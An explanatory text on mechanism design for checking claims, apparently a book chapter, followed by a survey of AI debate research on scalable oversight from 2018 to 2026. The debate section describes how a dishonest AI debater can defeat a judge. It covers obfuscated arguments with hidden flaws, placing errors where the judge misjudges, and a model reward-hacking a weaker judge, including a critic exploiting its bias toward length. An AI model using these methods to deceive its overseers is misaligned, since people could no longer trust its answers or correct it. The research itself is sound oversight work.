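In this model, the speaker's type is a list of scores, one for each aspect and none below zero. The speaker makes a claim, and the judge checks one aspect, learns its exact value, and forms a belief about the whole type. The speaker's payoff *V* depends only on that belief. It never falls when a believed score rises, and it is zero if the judge believes that every score is zero. The judge wants only to learn the type. He can commit to a way of choosing the check, but he has no control over *V*. For example, an interviewer may decide which skill to test but then have to report honestly to a supervisor, who sets the salary.

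A yes-or-no ruling is the special case in which *V* has only two values. Undeserving speakers have nothing to lose by lying in this case, which is why some errors were unavoidable in the 2004 model. If the payoff rises gradually, a speaker with middling scores earns something by being honest. He loses that payoff if the judge catches him lying and assumes the worst, and this loss works like the fine in the deterrence condition.

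### Testing one skill out of two

Carroll and Egorov's main example is a firm that wants to hire a programmer and has time to test either math or coding. Suppose each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and a candidate's payoff is the total score the firm believes she has. Eva has 6 in math and 2 in coding.

If the firm always tests math, it learns nothing about her coding. If it lets her choose the test, she picks math, her better subject. The firm sees the 6 and infers that her coding score is below 6, and 3 on average. It therefore estimates her total at 9, when the true total is 8.

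The firm can learn both scores if it asks for them and tests each skill with a probability equal to that skill's share of the claimed total. If the test contradicts the claim, the firm treats both scores as zero. The table shows what Eva gets from various claims:

| Claimed math and coding scores | Chance of a math test | Payoff after a math test | Payoff after a coding test | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
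| 6 and 2 (the truth) | 3/4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 and 6 | 1/2 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 and 18 | 1/4 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 and 2 | 5/6 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 and 10 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row includes an impossible score to show that even a huge exaggeration doesn't help Eva. If she states a score correctly, the chance that the firm tests it is that score divided by the claimed total, and she gets the claimed total if it does. Each correct score therefore adds its own value to her average payoff and each false one adds nothing, so no claim can bring her more than her true total on average.

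These are the only odds that keep candidates honest when the payoff is a simple sum. A candidate with 6 in math and 0 in coding gets 6 on average whether she tells the truth or claims Eva's scores. She would lie if the firm tested coding any less often after that claim, and a candidate with 0 in math and 2 in coding would lie if it tested math any less often.

The firm doesn't need to know how common each type is, because the odds don't depend on it. It also doesn't need to commit to the odds, as long as tests are free. Once the firm has heard the claim, it expects any test to confirm what the candidate said, so it is willing to choose a test at random. Candidates who dislike risk have even less reason to lie, because lying replaces a certain payoff with a gamble.

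### Substitutes and complements

Whether the firm can learn everything depends on how the skills combine to determine the candidate's payoff. Two skills are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In the tables below, a candidate has or lacks each skill, and each number is her payoff if the firm believes she has that combination of skills.

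| Substitutes | No coding | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| No math | 0 | 6 |
| Math | 6 | 8 |

| Complements | No coding | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| No math | 0 | 2 |
| Math | 2 | 8 |

In the first table, either skill is worth 6 on its own but adds only 2 when the other is already present. In the second, either is worth 2 on its own but adds 6 when the other is present. A payoff is *submodular* if a higher score in one aspect never increases the gain from a higher score in another, and *strictly supermodular* if it always does. A simple sum is a borderline case that counts as submodular.

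Suppose a candidate with one skill claims to have both, and the firm tosses a coin to decide which to test. She gets 8 half the time, or 4 on average. If the skills are substitutes, she would get 6 by telling the truth, so she doesn't lie. If they are complements, she would get only 2 by telling the truth, so she lies. The firm can't prevent this with one test, because it would have to test coding at least three quarters of the time to stop candidates who know only math from lying, and math at least three quarters of the time to stop those who know only coding.

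Carroll and Egorov proved that the judge can always learn everything if the payoff is submodular and never can if it is strictly supermodular. In their formula for submodular payoffs, the judge adds the claimed aspects one at a time in a fixed order and checks each with a probability equal to the share of the total payoff it adds. In the first table, math adds 6 of the total payoff of 8 and coding adds the other 2, so he tests math three quarters of the time.

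Many payoffs fall between these two cases. With two aspects, the exact condition is that

*V*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *V*(*x*, 0) + *V*(0, *y*)

for all scores *x* and *y*. With more aspects, the judge also has to deter people who lie about only one of many. Suppose one skill is worth 4, any two are worth 5, and all three are worth 9. Somebody with two skills who claims the third gets 9 unless the firm tests the missing skill, so the firm has to test it at least 4/9 of the time. The same is true of each skill, and three times 4/9 is more than 1.

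The general condition covers all such cases. For any type *a* and any group *S* of aspects, let *a<sub>S</sub>* be the type with the same scores in *S* and zeros elsewhere. Give each group a weight *λ<sub>S</sub>* that is not negative, so that the weights of the groups containing any particular aspect add up to 1. The judge can learn everything if and only if

*V*(*a*) ≤ Σ *λ<sub>S</sub>V*(*a<sub>S</sub>*)

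for every type and every such choice of weights. In the example with three skills, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives 7.5 on the right, which is less than 9.

The condition fails in some common situations. The firm can't learn everything if the job requires both skills and the weaker one determines the candidate's payoff, or if pay rises much faster than skill. For example, if Eva's payoff were the square of her total, being believed about both scores would be worth 64 to her, but the scores would be worth only 36 and 4 separately. If only the better skill counts, the firm can learn everything by testing whichever skill the candidate says is better.

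An employer who cares only about the payoff *V*, not the separate scores, faces the same limit. Carroll and Egorov show that, under a mild assumption, if some mechanism always reveals *V*, another reveals every aspect.

### What a caught liar keeps

Carroll and Egorov suggest several interpretations of the seemingly odd rule that a firm should treat the candidate as if she had no skills, even when it has just seen a 6 in math. A company may refuse to hire anyone it catches lying, and an insurer may reject a whole claim if one part is false. Or the check may show that the stated value is wrong without revealing the true one.

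They also consider a judge who has to accept what the check reveals. If he catches a lie, the worst he can believe is that the other aspects are zero, so the liar still gets credit for the value he found. Full learning is still possible for every submodular payoff, but the simple formula for the odds may fail. Suppose only the better skill counts, and a candidate with 1 in each skill claims 1 in math and 2 in coding. Under the formula, the firm tests each skill half the time. She gets 2 after a math test and 1 after a coding test, so lying gets her 1.5 on average instead of 1. The firm can prevent this by always testing coding, the skill with the higher claim. For some payoffs that are not submodular, full learning is possible only if the judge may disregard the value he found.

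### Letting the candidate set the odds

The firm can ask Eva how likely each test should be instead of asking for her scores. She chooses a 3/4 chance of math and a 1/4 chance of coding, in proportion to her scores. If the firm then tests math and sees a 6, it infers that her coding score is a third of that, or 2. If it tests coding and sees a 2, it infers that her math score is 6.

She can't raise her average payoff by choosing other odds. If she asks for even odds, the firm assumes that her scores are equal. It puts her total at 12 after a math test and at 4 after a coding test, which again averages 8. In general, if her scores are *x* and *y* and she asks for a math test with probability *p*, the firm estimates her total at *x*/*p* after a math test and at *y*/(1 − *p*) after a coding test. Her average payoff is

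*p*(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *p*)(*y*/(1 − *p*)) = *x* + *y*.

She is therefore indifferent between the true odds and any other odds that leave both tests possible. If she dislikes risk, she strictly prefers the true odds, because only they give her the same payoff after either test.

This version works better when people make honest mistakes. Suppose Eva's true coding score is 1.9, though she thinks it is 2. In the first version, a coding test would contradict her claim and leave her with nothing. In this version, the firm sees 1.9 and estimates her total at 7.6, close to the true 7.9. For the same reason, this version also works when tests are slightly inaccurate. In a 2018 draft, Carroll and Egorov gave an example in which the judge learns the type almost perfectly when the error in the test is small.

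In this version, the firm is also no longer tempted to skip a test that costs a little money. It can learn only the ratio of Eva's scores from her odds, so it still needs a test to learn how good she is.

Carroll and Egorov extended this version to smooth, submodular payoffs that rise with every score at a rate neither close to zero nor unlimited. Each set of checking odds corresponds to a path of types that starts from zero. Along the path, each aspect contributes to the payoff in proportion to its chance of being checked, and the judge can tell from the value found how far along the path the speaker is.

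Carroll and Egorov see something similar in job interviews, where a candidate may suggest a few projects to discuss and nudge the interviewer toward one of them. But nudges are much less precise than stated odds, and the method relies on speakers knowing their relative strengths. They acknowledge that a professor who set a one-question exam this way might learn little, because a single answer is too little evidence of a student's ability and students may misjudge themselves. They leave open how many questions the exam should have, and how much a judge can learn when he can't learn everything.

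### When the speaker picks the fact

In Antic and Chakraborty's model, the judge makes a yes-or-no ruling and the speaker decides which fact to show. The speaker may then win every case, as in the example of the lawyer with two testimonies. The exact condition for this comes from Philip Hall's 1935 theorem about matching. An undeserving type and a deserving type are linked if the speaker could show the same fact in both cases. If all types are equally likely and all errors are equally bad, the speaker can win every case if and only if every group of undeserving types is linked to at least as many deserving types as the group has members. In general, the condition is that, for every such group, the judge would not lose on average by accepting the group together with all the deserving types linked to it.

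In one of their examples, a politician wants to pass every bill. He knows which of three citizens a bill would help and which it would hurt, but he can show its effect on only one of them. The judge wants to pass bills that help a majority. Out of every 18 bills, the numbers are:

| Citizens the bill helps | Number of bills | Judge's gain from passing each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 2 |
| Two | 6 (two for each pair) | 1 |
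| One | 6 (two for each citizen) | −1 |
| None | 3 | −2 |

If a bill helps only one citizen, the politician shows that citizen. If it helps two, he shows the one it hurts. If it helps all three or none, he picks a citizen at random. When the judge sees that a bill helps the first citizen, it is twice as likely to help only him as to help everybody. But passing a bill that helps everybody gains twice as much as passing one that helps only him loses, so the judge is just willing to pass it. When he sees that a bill hurts the first citizen, it is twice as likely to hurt only him as to hurt everybody, and again the judge is just willing to pass it. He passes all 18 bills and gains nothing overall.

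The politician therefore sometimes shows an unfavorable fact about a bill that deserves to pass. If he showed a citizen who was hurt only when nobody benefited, the judge would recognize the bills that helped nobody. Understating some good cases keeps the judge from identifying those bills. The politician has no reason to abandon this strategy after seeing a bill, because he already wins every time.

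If the politician can't save every bad bill, he saves the ones he cares about most. The judge's average payoff doesn't depend on which bills those are, because all of the politician's best strategies leave the judge with the same total loss.

The judge can limit the damage by deciding in advance which facts to admit. If he insists on hearing about the first citizen, he gains 8 over the 18 bills. Antic and Chakraborty proved that naming the aspects in advance is at least as good as any other choice of admissible facts when any combination of values is possible and the speaker must always show a fixed number of aspects. The judge would gain 9 by making the politician name two citizens who benefit and checking one of them at random. If he knew everything, he would gain 12.

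He can reach 12 if the politician can also prove whether a bill helps a majority, by admitting only that fact. Antic and Chakraborty use a similar example to show that a judge who sets the rules may prefer a speaker with more evidence. If the judge can't set the rules, extra evidence can only help the speaker.

In a 2022 draft, Antic and Chakraborty also announced conditions under which a judge facing a speaker who can't commit would make every ruling as if he knew all the facts. They left out the section that was to state and prove those conditions, and in the 2024 version they describe the speaker's best strategy without commitment as ongoing work.

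In some models of selected evidence, speakers don't understate their case. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on a model with an equilibrium in which the speaker shows his most favorable pieces of evidence. The results agreed with the theory's main qualitative predictions.

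## A judge who inspects one disputed claim in AI debate, 2018 to 2026

A judge who chooses what to check has to guess where a lie might be. If the speaker has a rival who knows the facts, the judge can let the rival choose. Since 2018, computer scientists have studied this arrangement as a way to supervise artificial intelligence. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, so they need people who can tell good answers from bad ones. This gets harder as the answers draw on more knowledge than the people judging them have.

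*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) gives the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before it, so the judge only has to decide whether Bob's last claim about passports is right. Alice would have lost if she had switched to Hawaii instead of defending Alaska.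 The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and temperature, but relies on each side having made its best reply at every turn.

### Halving a dispute

Irving and colleagues show how two sides can narrow a dispute about a long calculation to a single step. Suppose a company's accounts start from a balance of zero and contain 1,048,576 transactions. Alice states a final balance, and Bob says it is wrong.

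Alice first has to state the balance after half of the transactions. If Bob rejects that figure, the dispute moves to the first half. If he accepts it, the error must come later, so the dispute moves to the second half. Alice then states the balance in the middle of the disputed half, and they continue in the same way. If she added $100 too much at transaction 700,000, the dispute narrows as follows:

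| Halvings so far | Transactions still in dispute | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,361 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
| 10 | 699,393 to 700,416 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 700,000 | 1 |

After 20 halvings, one transaction is left. The two sides agree on the balance before it and disagree on the balance after it, so the judge looks up the transaction and does one sum.

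Alice can't save a false total by inventing balances along the way, because the disputed stretch always starts from a true balance and ends with a false one. At first it runs from the opening zero, which is right, to the total, which is wrong. If Alice gives a false balance for the midpoint, Bob disputes the first half, and if she gives a true one, he disputes the second. Once the stretch is down to a single transaction, that transaction must contain an error, because it leads from a true balance to a false one. If Alice's total is correct, she can give the true balance every time, and Bob will never reach a transaction with an error.

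In theory, if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This includes calculations that would take far too long to run, as long as they need little memory. With only one debater, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. In one of their methods, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If there are *s* operations with two inputs each, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which operation Bob means, and three more for its inputs and output. For 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 23 bits. The judge can't do much better, because he has to read at least log₂ *n* bits if the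 answer depends on every one of *n* input bits.

### When the rival can't find the flaw

Bob's knowledge makes the single check effective. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. If Bob knows where it is, he can point to it every time. By the deterrence condition, a random check would discourage lying only if the penalty were at least 999 times the gain from the lie, while with Bob's help any penalty is enough.

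But Bob may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. If Bob has to guess among 1,000 steps, he does no better than the random check.

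Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these two statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the judge asks for a further division of the range, the honest debater has the same difficulty.

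The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's correct proof, saying that it contains an error he can't find. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a rival who insists that one of its steps is wrong. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a proof about a fast test looks very different from a search for factors. In the physics debates, they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

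They also describe a recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He then defends that claim with further claims of the same kind. If ten such claims are unrelated, the chance that all are true is only about one in 1,000. He can therefore expect some to be false, and can use the false ones to support his answer without knowing which they are.

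Honest arguments aren't noticeably shorter than dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, less than half of each contained about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaws in it. For that, the argument must be short relative to the available computing power, or it must take many errors to overturn it.

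### Writing out every step

In the debate described in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater, Bob, reviews every step and objects to one, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw because each step can be judged by itself. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, and the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if its opponent has unlimited computing.

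For example, an AI system may draft a contract of several hundred pages. A human expert would need days to read it, but would need to check only a few sentences if a second system read everything and pointed out the worst mistake.

The method requires Alice to produce an entire argument that people could verify in full if they had enough time. That rules out answers a system reaches by a shortcut it can't spell out. Both systems also need to predict very accurately how a person would judge any step.

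Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also consider steps that people may judge differently. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

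This works well only if small errors in the individual judgments can't add up to a wrong conclusion. Let *K* be the largest possible ratio of the change in the final answer's probability to the largest change in any single judgment's probability. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*². If *K* is as large as the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,024 for the company's accounts, the method no longer saves anything. Even when *K* is 1, the published formula gives a figure of millions of judgments on the disputed step. That many is certain to be enough, but fewer may do.

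### Arguments that survive a few errors

Two later protocols developed the other possibility, an argument that a few errors can't overturn. The first, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. They continue until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

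Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. Bob says that each has a 90 percent chance of being true but that they can't all be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 if the judge finds it true and loses 0.9 if he finds it false. He will find it true nine times in ten, so she gains nothing on average. She can't correct Bob's estimates because she doesn't know where the flaw is, although not knowing protected her when Bob had to point to it.

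Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't improve on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that he can find them with limited extra computing, but their bound on his effort contains the factor *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 128 for two claims and more than 10 billion for ten.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and people accept the majority view. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so *ρ* is 4. But if a conclusion needs all *q* of its supporting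 claims, one error is enough to overturn it, so *ρ* is *q*.

Alice may therefore lose with a correct argument if she can't find a stable version of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. They revised the paper in July 2026 after finding that the original definition of stability had led to an error in the main theorem.

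*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice says which of the smaller claims are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, Bob can win at once by showing this. Otherwise he picks one of the claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 studies really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he catches her more than a quarter of the time. If she had said that only 50 studies support the conclusion, a single false claim could change the result, and he might find it only once in 50 tries. The protocol doesn't allow her to rely on such a narrow majority.

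For more complicated arguments, Bob uses a linear program to calculate the probability of picking each claim. He then finds a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ* at each level. With *ρ* equal to 4 and three levels, he catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and he has about a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once in 300 debates. If Alice divides every claim into 99 smaller ones, Bob would need 970,299 judgments to check every claim at the third level.

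Under this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 protocol has a weaker guarantee. A dishonest Alice loses only on average over many questions, and only to a Bob who has adapted to her way of arguing.

Neither protocol helps when every step has to be right. In the company's accounts, each stretch of transactions is correct only if both of its halves are, so *ρ* is 2 at each of 20 levels. If Bob doesn't know where the error is, his chance of finding it in one debate may be as low as 1 in 2²⁰, so he might as well check the transactions one by one. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from requesting one judgment after another. To do better, researchers would have to know something about the structure of those judgments.

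*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different approach, in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without a rival.

### Judges who see part of the evidence

Most experiments test something looser than these protocols. In the first, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal to the judge, a third program that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could lie about a pixel. The honest program got credit only if it could win against each of the nine false digits.

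The judge recognized 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent from six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. Much of these gains came from requiring the liar to name a digit in advance. When the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels suggested, accuracy was only 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

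The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only bright pixels. An honest program couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. The judge had also learned to recognize digits from random pixels, so it didn't account for the programs choosing which pixels to reveal.

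Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models, the kind of AI system that produces text. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story, but a tool marked any quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges answered without help, and others talked to a single AI adviser who argued for the right answer half of the time. The table shows how often the judges were right:

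| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that had read the whole story answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, but worse when a single adviser was more persuasive. People who judged wrongly after a debate usually did so because the honest debater had made a weak case, often with poorly chosen quotations.

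They warn that these results depend on verified quotations, because without them the dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also note that their judges read the entire debate, whereas the stricter 2018 proposal has the judge settle only one part of it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which the debaters had no hidden text or other privileged information, but were copies of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Judges chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The human experiments produced 507 judgments in all.

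Reading a debate corrected many false beliefs and raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is only somewhat better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two statements. A single adviser made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

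Results varied when weaker language models judged the debates. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

These studies used models without training them further, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train one. The model learned to solve math problems by training on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, which saw its written solutions but not the reasoning that led to them or the correct answers. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic and write an objection for the judge to read.

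Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Adding the critic closed a little under half of the gap between the first and last figures.

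The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its objections grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge overrated long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to cap objections at 150 words, although they acknowledge that a longer explanation might sometimes have helped the judge. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors in which training made the model more accurate, but the critic still misled the judge with spurious objections.

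They also cite Elasky and co-authors, who found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. One would expect this if debate works because the critic knows where to look.

### Comparison with the economic models

Research on AI debate mostly builds on the theory of computation, but some of it uses game theory. For example, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) mentions debate alongside work by Bergemann and co-authors, who apply mechanism design to AI systems with unknown preferences and abilities. The comparisons below are an interpretation rather than results from this research.

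In the basic rule for the 2001 debate, Anna and Ben could show only true facts that favored their own side. AI debaters may say anything, as Anna could in the variant where she named three reports and Ben refuted her by showing one. Halving a dispute extends this idea to claims with many more parts. In both cases, the last piece of evidence must be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

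Judge error is a more serious problem in AI debate than in most of the economic models. Suppose the judge always misjudges the same 1 percent of steps. If he checked a step at random, he would be wrong 1 percent of the time. But a calculation with 1,048,576 steps has more than 10,000 that he would misjudge, and a dishonest Alice who knows which they are can put her error in one of them. Even if Bob leads the judge to that error, the judge will rule for Alice. Similarly, a dishonest Bob can lead the judge to a correct step that the judge will reject.

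In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how to deal with a judge who is wrong about some questions. Carro and colleagues cite later work by Voudouris and co-authors, who show that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggest that a varied jury may reduce the risk.

Penalties work differently too. Economists usually take as given what a speaker wants and how much he can lose. In AI debate, the developer chooses the rewards, so neither the law nor the speaker's wealth limits the penalty for a lie. But the system has to be able to learn from those rewards. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round. With *ρ* equal to 4 and three levels, their theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/256 of the largest amount at stake in the last round. Random variation in training could easily obscure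 such a small advantage.

The theory also assumes that the systems' only goal is to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers systems that also have other goals, and points out that a system can follow the rules, argue honestly, and still reveal information in the transcript that it shouldn't.

Commitment matters less for the ruling than for the check. A judge who finds an error in the disputed transaction knows that Alice's total is wrong and has no reason to rule for her, so the rule is credible. But if training succeeds and Alice is always honest, the developer pays for human judgments that never find an error and is tempted to stop paying, like the tax office that expects honest reports. Irving and colleagues suggest saving most of the cost by training another model to predict the human rulings and letting it judge most of the debates. They would also stop holding debates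 once training is over, and rely on the system to keep giving answers it could have defended in one.
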